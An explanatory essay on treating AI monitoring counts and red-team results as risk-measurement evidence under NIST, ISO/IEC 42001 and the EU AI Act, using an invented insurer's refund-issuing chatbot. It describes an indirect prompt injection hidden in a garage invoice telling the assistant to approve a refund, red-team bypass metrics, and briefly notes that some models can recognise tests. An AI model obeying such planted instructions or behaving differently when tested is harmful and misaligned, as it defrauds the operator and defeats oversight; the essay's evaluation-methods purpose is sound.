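# Using monitoring metrics and red-team results as evidence in AI risk measurement

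## What separates a record, a test result and a measurement

AI risk measurement is the attempt to quantify how often an AI system fails and how much harm those failures cause. Organisations that run such systems have two main sources of data for this. The first is monitoring, in which the system records its own operation, software scans the records for problems, and someone counts what the software finds. The second is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system, usually before a release, to see where it breaks. Frameworks for managing AI risk call for evidence from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and organisations often offer their monitoring counts and red-team results as that evidence.

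Whether evidence is good enough depends on the claim it is meant to support. A record, such as a stored conversation, can establish that a failure happened, and a test result, such as a successful attack, establishes that a failure can happen under the conditions of that attack. Neither gives the frequency of the failure among ordinary customers, which is usually what a manager or an auditor is asking about. Finding that frequency requires defining it exactly and estimating it with a stated error, and only the resulting estimate should be called a measurement.

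### Risk and the four parts of TEVV

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. NIST (2025) restated this definition in its report on the ARIA pilot, a trial evaluation of chatbot applications. The definition does not include a formula, but the simplest choice is to multiply the two. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand and costs £20 then has an expected cost of 2p per conversation, as does one that occurs in one conversation in a million and costs £20,000. In a service with 200,000 conversations a month, the £20 failure would happen about 200 times a month and the £20,000 failure about once every five months. A count of events leaves out the size of the consequences, so a team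 that watched only the counts would spend nearly all its time on the £20 failure.

A household smoke alarm illustrates the four parts of TEVV. Testing means making the alarm do something and recording what happens, such as holding a smouldering match under it and timing how long it takes to sound. Evaluation means judging the result, for instance that twenty seconds is too slow for a kitchen. Verification means comparing the alarm with its specification, which might require 85 decibels at three metres. Validation means checking that the alarm works for its intended use, in this case whether it wakes the people in a house who sleep behind closed doors, one of them without her hearing aids. An alarm can pass verification and fail validation, and measuring its volume again will never reveal the failure. NIST takes its definition of validation from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, which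 requires "objective evidence" that the product meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

### An invented insurer

The following example and its figures are invented. An insurer runs a customer assistant built on a language model. The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, uses the text of the insurer's insurance policies to answer questions, and can issue small refunds without human approval. Three automatic detectors monitor it. The first checks for prompt injections, meaning text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The second checks for grounding failures, which are answers, or claims in them, that the source documents do not support. The third checks for policy violations, which are answers or actions that break the operator's written rules. A red team tests the assistant before each release.

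The insurer's log is the stored record of prompts, answers, calls to the refund tool and detector alerts in the running system. A flag is a detector alert that marks a conversation that may contain an attack or a failure. A monitoring metric is a number computed from the log at regular intervals, such as flags per 1,000 conversations.

A red-team finding has a different origin, because a tester set out to produce it. In the ARIA pilot, NIST instructed its red teamers to "break" the applications' guardrails, while its field testers used the same applications to plan a meal or a trip. The red teamers' questionnaire asked how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded. Without the number of tries, a finding shows that a failure is possible but not whether it took two attempts or two thousand. Knowing that the failure is possible is often enough for a developer to fix the flaw. *Comparison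 requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming traditionally served this qualitative purpose, and that practitioners now increasingly turn its results into attack success rates, the share of attacks that someone judged successful.

Both test results and monitoring data are needed because tests before release take place in controlled settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that developers must repeat TEVV after a system goes into use. From three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they derived six categories of monitoring. The insurer's detectors fit three of them: security, functionality and compliance. Its dashboard doesn't cover the other three, which are operational monitoring (whether the service runs consistently), human factors (whether people find it transparent and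 of high quality) and large-scale impacts.

### One message on its way to the dashboard

Suppose a customer of the fictional insurer asks for a refund and attaches a garage invoice containing a hidden instruction for AI systems to approve the payment. This is an indirect injection because the instruction is in material the assistant reads, rather than typed by the user as in a direct injection. The customer may not know the instruction is there. The assistant reads the invoice, ignores the instruction and passes the request to a human employee.

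For this event to become a number, people at the insurer must already have made a string of decisions, some of them without noticing.

1. *What to store.* For privacy's sake the log may hold the customer's message but not the text of the attachment. Then no later reviewer can confirm that there was an injection.
2. *What the detector reads.* A detector that scans only typed messages will miss this one entirely.
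3. *Where to set the threshold.* Detectors of this kind usually produce a score. A score of 0.74 becomes a flag if the threshold is 0.7 and disappears if it is 0.8.
4. *What to count.* The customer, getting no refund, sends the invoice twice more. That makes three flagged messages or one flagged conversation.
5. *Whether an attempt is enough.* The attack failed. It belongs in a count of attempts and not in a count of failures.
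6. *Whether anyone checks.* The dashboard can show raw flags, or only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.
7. *What to divide by.* All conversations is the obvious choice. Conversations with attachments would be a better one if the question is how risky attachments are.

If the insurer scans attachments, sets the low threshold, counts conversations and divides by all 200,000 of them, the event adds 0.005 flags per 1,000 conversations to the dashboard figure. With the higher threshold, it adds nothing, although neither the customer's behaviour nor the assistant's has changed.

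The same thing happens with real data. In the ARIA pilot, four annotators made 964 risk annotations on test dialogues, and one question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. In 111 cases they could not tell, and in 223 they never reached the question because of their answer to the previous one. The violation rate is 29% if only the yes and no answers count and 19% if all 964 annotations do. After calibration of the annotators, NIST reports 49 yes and 218 no answers, or 18% yes. The calibrated set is much smaller, so the annotators' change of standard may not explain the whole difference. Anyone quoting a violation rate from this pilot would need to say which annotations it counts and whether it comes from before or after calibration.

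Combining scores also requires choosing a method. NIST gave each ARIA application a risk score from 0 to 10 for fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. A meal-planning application scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 respectively. Its overall score was 6.30, the highest of the three, and NIST's two other example applications were also given their highest score. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16. Taking the worst result is a defensible way to treat risk, but a reader who sees only the overall score can't tell that it came from the fixed prompts and that red teaming produced a lower score.

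### From a concept to a number

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a scheme from the social sciences that puts these decisions in order. It starts from a background concept, such as "safety", which different people understand differently. Systematization turns the concept into a precise definition. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, something that a person or a machine can actually apply, and execution of the instrument yields the number. For the invented insurer the chain might look like this:

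| | Injections | Grounding failures | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Resistance to manipulation | Trustworthy answers | Proper conduct |
| Precise definition | A conversation containing text, typed or attached, that tries to make the assistant follow an attacker's instructions | An answer with at least one claim that the supplied documents do not support | An answer or refund that breaks one of the insurer's written rules |
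| Instrument | A detector that scores messages and attachments | A detector that compares answers with the documents | A detector that checks answers and refunds against the rules |
| Number | Flagged conversations per 1,000 | Flagged share of answers | Flagged conversations per 1,000 |

A chain can break at any link. The injection column has a fault near the top, because the concept is the assistant's resistance but the definition counts attempts, and the number of attempts depends on the attackers. An assistant that resisted every attack could therefore show the same figure as one that resisted none. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of fault a conceptual gap. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly definition, under which a system misbehaves whenever its response contains the word "hibiscus". A program could measure that almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing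 to do with safety.

A test's definition of failure also needs scrutiny. ARIA counts a guardrail as violated when an application releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. An assistant that refuses everything would therefore fail whenever it was asked for permitted content, but it would score perfectly if only the release of prohibited content counted. ARIA's red teamers also tried to extract television spoilers, which NIST chose as a stand-in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Using spoilers makes the test harmless to run, but it assumes that an application that protects spoilers poorly will also protect a customer's address poorly. The spoiler results cannot confirm that assumption.

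The word "measurement" also has a looser use. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as "any type of measurement" and list tracking and data collection among its forms, so the insurer's log would count as a measurement under their usage. That breadth makes sense for a survey of everything organisations do after deployment, but the stricter usage is better for judging evidence, because an organisation can collect data for years before anyone decides what the data are about. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods and common terminology in this field as nascent. Two companies that both report an "injection rate" may well have made different choices at every link of the chain.

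### Systematic error and chance

Once a definition is in place, there is a true quantity to aim at, the estimand. For the insurer it could be the share of all the assistant's answers in a month that contain an unsupported claim. Suppose the assistant gives $N$ answers, and let $s_i$ be 1 if an ideal expert with unlimited time would find such a claim in answer $i$, and 0 if not. The estimand is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

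Nobody has the ideal expert's verdicts. The insurer has a judge, the person or program that decides in practice whether an output counts as a failure, and it may apply the judge only to a random sample of $n$ answers. With $J_i$ for the judge's verdict on answer $i$ of the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i ,$$

and its distance from the truth splits into two parts:

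$$\hat\theta - \theta = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta\big) + \big(\hat\theta - \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]$ is the average estimate over many repetitions of the same procedure. The first bracket is systematic error, the part that repetition does not cure. It is a failure of validity, the extent to which a number reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. The second bracket is chance variation from one repetition to the next. A procedure with little of it is reliable.

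More data reduces random error but not systematic error. If 5% of a system's answers are failures, and a judge catches half of them and never raises a false alarm, a random sample of 400 answers will give an estimate of around 2.5%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 0.8 percentage points. With 40,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.08 points, but the estimate is still about half the true value. A confidence interval computed in the usual way would be narrow and far below 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues direct most of their criticism of red-teaming practice at systematic errors like this one, which confidence intervals and significance tests do not catch.

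Running the judge on every conversation removes that month's sampling variation but not the judge's errors. It also doesn't establish what will happen the next month, because language models can respond differently to the same input and customers change what they ask. People nearly always want to make claims that go beyond the data they have.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim using a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the first group did better is descriptive, and it is true of those patients. The claim that future patients would do better is inferential and needs statistics to support it. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, because it also depends on side effects, perhaps on cost, and on whether three-year survival was the right outcome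 to measure. People often use the same dashboard figure to support all three kinds of claim. The insurer's count of last month's flags is descriptive, "the assistant makes fewer unsupported claims than it did in spring" is inferential, and "the assistant is safe enough to issue refunds" is evaluative.

### "Super intelligence" in NIST's documents

The NIST documents use two terms for the same technologies. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), and NIST's *Super intelligence* page carries a notice that the institute is changing its communications accordingly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, under which SI covers the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. SI therefore includes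 an insurer's chatbot and does not have the usual meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems shows the substitution of "SI" for "AI". The abstract of the 2025 edition refers to challenges in the "life cycle of AI systems" (NIST, 2025), while the same sentence in the draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), has "life cycle of SI systems". NIST's November draft of evaluation guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also uses the new term. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and its companion profile for generative AI (2024) predate the order and use the older term.

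## What the risk frameworks ask for

Risk frameworks consist largely of statements that an organisation should be able to support with evidence, such as that its system is secure or works as intended. A count of flags or a successful attack helps an auditor only as evidence for or against one of these statements. Whoever assembles the evidence has to find the right statement and work out what would show it to be true.

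NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size and in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers the assessment and tracking of those risks, and Manage covers the decisions and repairs that follow. Under Govern, the invented insurer would decide who may switch off the refund tool. Under Map, it would record that customers attach invoices and that an invoice can hide instructions. Under Measure, it would estimate how often the assistant follows such instructions, and under Manage it might cap automatic refunds at £20.

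Monitoring counts and red-team results belong mostly under Measure, but they depend on Map. Several Measure statements refer to risks "as identified in the MAP function", so a number about a risk that nobody mapped doesn't support any of them.

### Finding the statement that a number supports

Each function divides into categories and numbered subcategories, and each subcategory is a sentence or two long. Two companion documents from NIST add suggested actions. The Playbook covers AI in general. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) sorts the Playbook's actions for Measure under four recommendations and labels each action with its subcategory. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, July 2024) gives each action a code and lists the risks it concerns. MS-2.7-007, for example, is the seventh action under Measure 2.7.

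The subcategories differ in what an organisation has to prove. Measure 2.5 requires it to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and Measure 2.6 that the system is safe. Measure 2.7 requires it only to evaluate security and resilience and document the result. Suppose the insurer's red team gets the assistant to approve a refund in 30 of 100 attempts. A careful report of that exercise is good evidence for 2.7, because it shows that the evaluation was done and documented, but it is also evidence against the claim in 2.6 that the system is safe.

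The Profile's risk labels make the search quicker. Prompt injection comes under Information Security. The closest label to a grounding failure is Confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model states with confidence, but the two are different. An answer can go beyond the insurer's documents and still be true, or it can accurately repeat a document that is wrong. Policy violations have no label of their own because the operator writes the rules, so the right label depends on which rule the assistant broke.

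### Performance in realistic conditions: Measures 2.3 to 2.5

Measure 2.3 calls for measuring performance in conditions similar to deployment. The Playbook actions that Winters and Fergusson list include measuring false positives and false negatives, testing in conditions that nobody has optimised, and recording how the test setting differs from the real one. Test questions that the insurer's own staff wrote in full sentences about its most common policies would be weak evidence here, because customers mistype and some ask about a policy they bought in 2011. Logged conversations come from the real setting, so once the assistant is in use, a hand-checked random sample of them is about the best evidence available for 2.3. A red-team result meets the requirement only for a claim about performance under attack, and only to the extent that real attackers resemble the testers.

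The dashboard fits most naturally under Measure 2.4, which concerns monitoring in production. The Generative AI Profile has no actions for this subcategory, but the Playbook recommends comparing production metrics with the same metrics from tests before release, and checking outputs against newly collected correct answers. For the insurer, this comparison means running the same detector, with the same threshold, on the test conversations as well. If the team used a human reviewer before release and a detector afterwards, a difference between the two figures could come entirely from that change.

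Measure 2.5 covers validity and reliability, and requires the organisation to document how far its results generalise. The Playbook distinguishes construct validity (the test measures the concept it is supposed to measure), internal validity (other factors do not explain the result) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). It recommends standard methods for dealing with variation in results, such as confidence intervals and bootstrapping (recomputing an estimate on many random resamples of the data). A count of flags alone meets none of this, but a rate reported with an interval, a check of the detector and a description of the traffic it came from could meet most of it.

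For this subcategory, NIST's action MS-2.5-001 is to avoid extrapolating a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". The Profile's appendix says that a model's results on video games or professional licensing exams don't guarantee that it is valid or reliable in those fields, and that jailbreaking tests, in which someone tries to get a model past its restrictions, may not assess validity or reliability systematically. So neither one spectacular jailbreak nor a week in which the red team found nothing is enough to show whether the insurer's assistant is reliable for ordinary customers.

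For grounding failures, the most useful action is MS-2.5-003, under which an organisation reviews and verifies the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during monitoring. To verify a source, somebody has to open it. The insurer could start with an automatic grounding detector, but would still have to show that the detector's results agree with the judgments of people who had read the policy documents.

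### Safety: Measure 2.6

Under Measure 2.6, an organisation has to show that the system is safe, that the risk remaining after safeguards is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely.

A monitoring metric can show that a risk is within tolerance only after someone has set the tolerance. Suppose the insurer will accept £1,000 a month in wrongly paid refunds, and reviewers confirm 60 such refunds in a month, averaging £15. The confirmed loss is £900, which looks acceptable. But if the reviewers saw only half the real cases and the rest were of similar size, the loss was £1,800. The insurer can't tell from the count alone which figure is right, so for 2.6 it needs an estimate of what its detectors miss.

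Checking whether a system fails safely usually requires a deliberate test. The insurer could take the document store offline in a test environment and see whether the assistant passes customers to an employee or makes up an answer. The Playbook's actions include recording the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely, and repeating conditions similar to those of past incidents. A red team can do both, although a stress test doesn't have to simulate an attack.

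NIST also names response times among the safety metrics for 2.6. Logs are good evidence for these because they record when the alert occurred and when someone acted. However, response time is measured from detection, so a failure that no one noticed has none, and an insurer with poor detectors could report an excellent average.

### Security: Measure 2.7

NIST names the most metrics under Measure 2.7. The Playbook entry, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces, lists red-teaming activities, the frequency and rate of anomalous events, system down-time, incident response times and time-to-bypass. These metrics measure different things. The number of red-team exercises measures effort. The rate of anomalous events depends on the attackers and the detector as much as on the system. Down-time and response times measure resilience, the ability to return to normal after something goes wrong,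 and an organisation can recover quickly from attacks it should have stopped.

Time-to-bypass, the time an attacker needs to get around a safeguard, comes closest to measuring resistance, but it depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. An experienced tester may need ten minutes to bypass a safeguard that a beginner gives up on after a day, and clock time means little for a program that can make a thousand attempts in parallel. The insurer would have to report who attacked, what tools they used and how many attempts they made.

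In MS-2.7-004 of the Profile, NIST suggests metrics "that reflect the effectiveness of security measures", including the number of unauthorised access attempts, bypasses, extractions and penetrations. Like the insurer's injection count, the number of attempts depends on the attackers, so it doesn't directly measure effectiveness. Bypasses are a closer measure, though the organisation can count only the ones it discovers.

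Under MS-2.7-007, organisations red-team their systems to assess resilience against attacks that include prompt injection. This is the clearest call for red teaming in the Measure function, and attack results provide direct evidence for it. Under the Playbook, organisations also use red teaming to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. A single successful attack can be enough to show a mismatch, without measuring a success rate. For example, if the supplier has promised that the assistant never acts on instructions in an attachment, one refund approved because of instructions in a doctored invoice disproves the promise.

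Under MS-2.7-006, an organisation measures the rate at which it carries out the recommendations from its security checks and incidents. This evidence for 2.7 comes from neither logs nor attacks. If the red team recommended twelve repairs and the insurer has made nine, the rate is 75%. The rate shows how diligently the insurer follows recommendations, but not whether the nine repairs worked.

In the Profile's appendix, NIST advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in governance, policy or risk management. It doesn't set out a procedure for that analysis, but it cautions that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. NIST presents red teaming as a way to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and field tests with large groups of users as a way to estimate how likely risks and impacts are in real interactions. An organisation that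 reports its attack success rate as the probability of harm to customers is therefore using red teaming to make an estimate that NIST assigns to field testing.

### Policy violations and the quality of the metrics: Measures 2.8 and 2.13

Under MS-2.8-001, part of Measure 2.8 on transparency and accountability, organisations compile statistics on "actual policy violations", take-down requests and infringements of intellectual property. The word "actual" rules out unreviewed flags, but organisations don't have to estimate all violations. The insurer could therefore report the number its reviewers confirmed, as long as the label makes that clear. For example, it could report "41 confirmed violations", since "41 violations" would suggest that there were no others.

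MS-2.8-002 calls for documents rather than numbers, specifically the instructions the organisation gave its annotators and red-teamers. These are easy to lose and hard to reconstruct. Without them, a later reader can't tell whether reviewers counted a £21 refund as a violation of a £20 limit or let it pass as a rounding difference.

The Profile's clearest description of how to measure a failure's frequency in real use is in the fairness subcategory, Measure 2.11. NIST suggests measuring the prevalence of denigrating content by having people label a sub-sample of live traffic. The insurer could use the same method for unsupported answers or broken rules. Because the sample comes from all traffic, it would include failures that no detector flagged.

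Measure 2.13 covers the metrics themselves, and under MS-2.13-001 an organisation creates a measurement error model for each one, describing how the reported number departs from the true one. A simple model for the insurer's grounding detector needs its sensitivity (the share of unsupported answers it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of sound answers it wrongly flags). Suppose these are 80% and 3%. If 2% of answers are really unsupported, the detector flags about 4.5% of all answers, more than twice the true share, and nearly two-thirds of its flags are false. If the true share then doubles to 4%, the flagged share on the manager's dashboard rises by only about a third, to 6.1%.

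NIST wrote MS-2.13-001 for metrics used before deployment, but subcategory 2.13 covers all the metrics and processes an organisation uses in the Measure function, so there's no good reason to exempt a dashboard. The Playbook's actions for 2.13 also sensibly include considering descriptive approaches where the alternative is overly complex. For a failure that occurred four times in a year, a description of the four cases may be more useful than a model.

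### Tracking and feedback: Measures 3 and 4

The Measure 3 subcategories concern tracking risks over time, including those that are unexpected or hard to measure. A monthly metric can track a known risk if the detector and the definition stay the same. It's poor evidence for emerging risks, because a detector finds what its makers built it to find. For these risks, Winters and Fergusson list Playbook actions that include bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), research with users and ways for people to seek redress for faulty outputs. Exploratory red teaming also helps, and NIST recommends it elsewhere in the Profile for identifying unforeseen failure modes.

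Measure 3.3 requires organisations to give users channels for reporting problems and appealing outcomes, and to build this feedback into their evaluation metrics. Monitoring flags and red-team results do not meet this requirement. A customer who received a wrong answer about flood cover may discover the error only when a flood comes months later, and their complaint could be the first sign that the grounding detector missed it.

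Measure 1.1 requires organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and the Profile adds that they should explain why. If the insurer doesn't store attachments, it can't count the injections hidden in them. It could properly record the count as "Not measured, because we do not keep attachments", but recording zero would be false.

Measure 4 covers whether the measurements are valid in the setting where people use the system. For 4.1, the Playbook recommends comparing internal measurements with user feedback. Under 4.2, domain experts help check that the system performs consistently as intended, and the Profile's actions include regular adversarial testing and evaluation in real-world scenarios, which can reveal problems that controlled tests miss. For 4.3, which concerns improvement and decline, the Playbook's actions include defining baseline values and running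 a sensitivity analysis after an update to characterise the expected variation in performance. If the insurer's flags fall from 12 to 7 per 1,000 conversations after a new model arrives, the insurer can claim an improvement only after ruling out that the new model's failures are worded in a way the old detector doesn't recognise. One way to check is to have claims handlers read a sample of unflagged answers.

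### NIST's revision and its draft testing standard

Version 1.0 of the framework dates from January 2023, and according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, a revision was still in progress in August 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those subjects have little bearing on Measures 2.5, 2.7 or 2.13, so evidence filed under these measures will probably still apply after the revision, though the numbering might change. A file that records the version and the full wording of each requirement will be easier to update than one that holds only codes.

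A standard on TEVV is further off. NIST is preparing a "zero draft", a thorough proposal that it will hand to standards bodies for development. NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), explains that the US committee INCITS/AI would receive the draft and could propose it to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV document as a draft outline, while its companion on documentation had reached a first public draft. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe a task group for the TEVV draft and list August 2026 as the expected restart date for the consortium's activities.

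The finished standard won't specify how to measure attack success rates, because NIST has limited it to a general framework without specific methods, but its definitions could still matter. The outline uses evaluation as the broad term. It defines verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as a method of evaluation that must follow a specified and repeatable procedure. An open-ended red-team exercise in which testers improvise would not be a test by this definition, though it could be part of an evaluation. NIST also observes that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with usage in other fields, and that evaluation results are generally time-bound.

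*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) is a separate, more practical document. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. NIST published the first public draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. Organisations are not required to follow either document.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It is voluntary, but an independent body can certify that an organisation conforms to it, and a customer can require certification in a contract.

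Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure and when to analyse the results. It must also keep documented evidence of those results. The standard leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation, so the insurer could choose flags per 1,000 conversations, but it would need a reason to think that its method produces valid results. Annex A adds controls on verification and validation, monitoring in operation and event logs. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

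Certification applies to the management system, so a certificate would be evidence that the insurer has a process for measuring grounding failures, but not of how many failures occur.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, and its duties depend on the kind of system. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. This is stricter than anything in NIST's list, because the provider can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the red-team result. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the level of accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to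 monitor the system once it is on the market by actively and systematically collecting and analyzing performance data.

Having logs therefore satisfies Article 12 of the Act, but the provider has to analyze them before they can support its case under Articles 15 and 72.

Pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life and health insurance are on the Act's high-risk list. An assistant that answers questions and pays small refunds would probably fall outside that list, even if the invented insurer had customers in the EU. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a provider would need to check the current consolidated text for the date.

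The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the large models on which others build applications, began to apply in August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The insurer can ask for the test results, but the developer will not have tested the model with the insurer's documents, rules and refund tool.

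The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to monitor models after release and to evaluate them rigorously, with attention to internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means.

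Sector supervisors may have their own expectations. In the United States, the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has a supervisory framework for examiners with separate components on performance monitoring, testing and documentation.

| Requirement | Evidence it names | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Measure 2.3 | Performance measured in conditions similar to deployment | Voluntary |
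| NIST Measure 2.5 | Validity, reliability and documented limits; verified sources and citations | Voluntary |
| NIST Measure 2.6 | Remaining risk within tolerance; safe failure; response times | Voluntary |
| NIST Measure 2.7 | Red teaming; anomalous events, down-time, response times, time-to-bypass; access attempts and bypasses | Voluntary |
| NIST Measure 2.8 | Statistics on actual policy violations; instructions to annotators and red-teamers | Voluntary |
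| NIST Measure 2.13 | Measurement error models | Voluntary |
| NIST Measure 3 | Tracking of known and emerging risks; users' reports and appeals | Voluntary |
| NIST Measure 4 | Expert input; regular adversarial testing; evaluation in real-world scenarios | Voluntary |
| NIST draft TEVV standard | No specific methods | Draft outline; voluntary if adopted |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.1 | Documented results from methods chosen to be valid | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
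| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 12, 15 and 72 | Tests against thresholds set in advance; event logs; declared accuracy; data from use | Binding for high-risk systems from the date in the current text |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluation with documented adversarial testing | Binding on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Rigorous model evaluations; monitoring after release | Voluntary to sign |

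## Checking what the logs leave out

Unlike laboratory tests, logs record real use. Customers change the subject halfway through and attach photographs of the wrong document, and no test writer would think of everything they do. Logs are also large. A failure that happens once in 50,000 conversations would appear about four times a month in the invented insurer's 200,000 conversations, but a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it 98 times in 100. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that even after extensive testing, models don't always perform as expected in real use, and that some can recognise a test.

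These advantages apply only to the conversations in the log. Before using any number from it, the insurer has to find out which conversations the log includes, mostly by asking engineers and suppliers.

### What to establish before counting

A log should hold enough for an outsider to judge a conversation later, because nobody can collect missing evidence after an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises organisations to keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool and function calls, and queries to the retrieval system, which looks up documents. To judge grounding failures, the insurer also needs the retrieved passages, because the same query may return different wording after someone updates the policy documents. Amazon Web Services (2026) reported in a presentation on incident response that customers lack this kind of evidence, including prompt logs and the history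 of model versions.

Tool calls need their own check, because a refund costs money. The insurer can compare the log with its payment ledger without reading any conversations. If the ledger lists 1,900 refunds by the assistant last month and the log contains 1,750 refund calls, then 150 refunds have no matching call in the log.

The denominator needs a similar check. The log can't show how many conversations are missing from it, so the total has to come from a record kept for another purpose, such as the web server's traffic count or the model supplier's invoice. Suppose the insurer's web server counted 200,000 conversations and the log holds 170,000. The missing 30,000 turn out to be from the mobile app, whose contractor never connected it to the log.

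Records also expire. If the insurer deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps flags for two years, it can chart two years of flags but can check only the last month's flags against the conversations that triggered them.

The insurer should then list every person and program able to change or delete a record. The assistant shouldn't be on that list, and preferably neither should the team judged on the figures. An organisation can also compute a hash of each record, a short code derived from its contents, and store the hash somewhere else. If someone later edits the record, its hash will no longer match the stored one. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the record was accurate when the system wrote it.

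The record of each flag needs to include the detector's version, the threshold and the date. Storing the detector's raw score for every conversation, flagged or not, is better still, because an analyst can then apply one threshold to the whole period.

### The missing 15%

Suppose reviewers have established that 2% of the logged conversations contain a failure. Let $m$ be the unlogged share of all conversations, $f$ the failure rate among the logged ones and $u$ the unknown failure rate among the unlogged ones. The overall rate is

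$$r = (1-m)f + mu .$$

With $m = 0.15$ and $f = 0.02$, the first term is 0.017. Since $u$ could be anything from 0 to 1,

$$0.017 \le r \le 0.167 .$$

The overall failure rate therefore lies anywhere from 1.7% to 16.7%. In conversations, the insurer has 3,400 known failures and 30,000 unknowns.

The width of this range always equals the unlogged share, so reviewing more of the logged conversations doesn't narrow it, and neither does a lower logged rate. If the logged rate fell from 2% to 1%, the range would become 0.85% to 15.85%, which overlaps nearly all of the old one. The insurer couldn't claim that the assistant had improved without some assumption about the app.

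The top of the range is implausible, since every app conversation would have to fail, but ruling it out requires an assumption, which the insurer should write down. Analysts usually assume that unlogged conversations fail as often as logged ones ($u = f$), which gives exactly 2%. They make this assumption without saying so whenever they divide logged failures by logged conversations and call the result the assistant's failure rate. It would be reasonable if the gap had nothing to do with what people were asking, as when a storage fault drops about every seventh record. It's much weaker here, because people on phones may type shorter questions and attach more photographs. Even a storage fault can be a problem if it happens on the night of a storm, when the servers are overloaded with questions about flood cover.

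A more cautious assumption is that app conversations fail at most three times as often as the others, though that factor still needs to be justified. Then $u$ is at most 6%, and the overall rate lies between 1.7% and 2.6%.

The insurer would do better to collect some data. Suppose it logs a random 200 app conversations and reviewers find failures in ten of them. The failure rate in the sample is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 9.0%. The overall rate is then about 2.5%, or between 2.1% and 3.0% if the rate from the existing logs is exact. Reading 200 conversations has shrunk the range from 15 percentage points to about one. This still assumes that app conversations from the sampling period resemble those from the rest of the month.

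### How other gaps move a metric

Several suppliers may each hold part of a conversation. A doctored invoice might be in the chat platform's records and the resulting refund in the payment processor's, and neither record looks wrong by itself. Splitting conversations can also lower the flag rate by counting some of them twice. If a tenth of 200,000 conversations pass to a second supplier and get a new ID there, the logs hold 220,000 records, and the same flags give a rate of 10.9 per 1,000 instead of 12.

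When the insurer changes its detector or threshold, flag rates from before and after the change aren't comparable. If it still has the old conversations, it can fix this by rescoring them with the new detector or threshold. Suppose flags fall from 12 per 1,000 in March to 9 in April, but the insurer installed a new detector on 1 April. It runs the new detector on March's conversations and gets 8 per 1,000, so flags rose from 8 to 9 when measured with the same detector.

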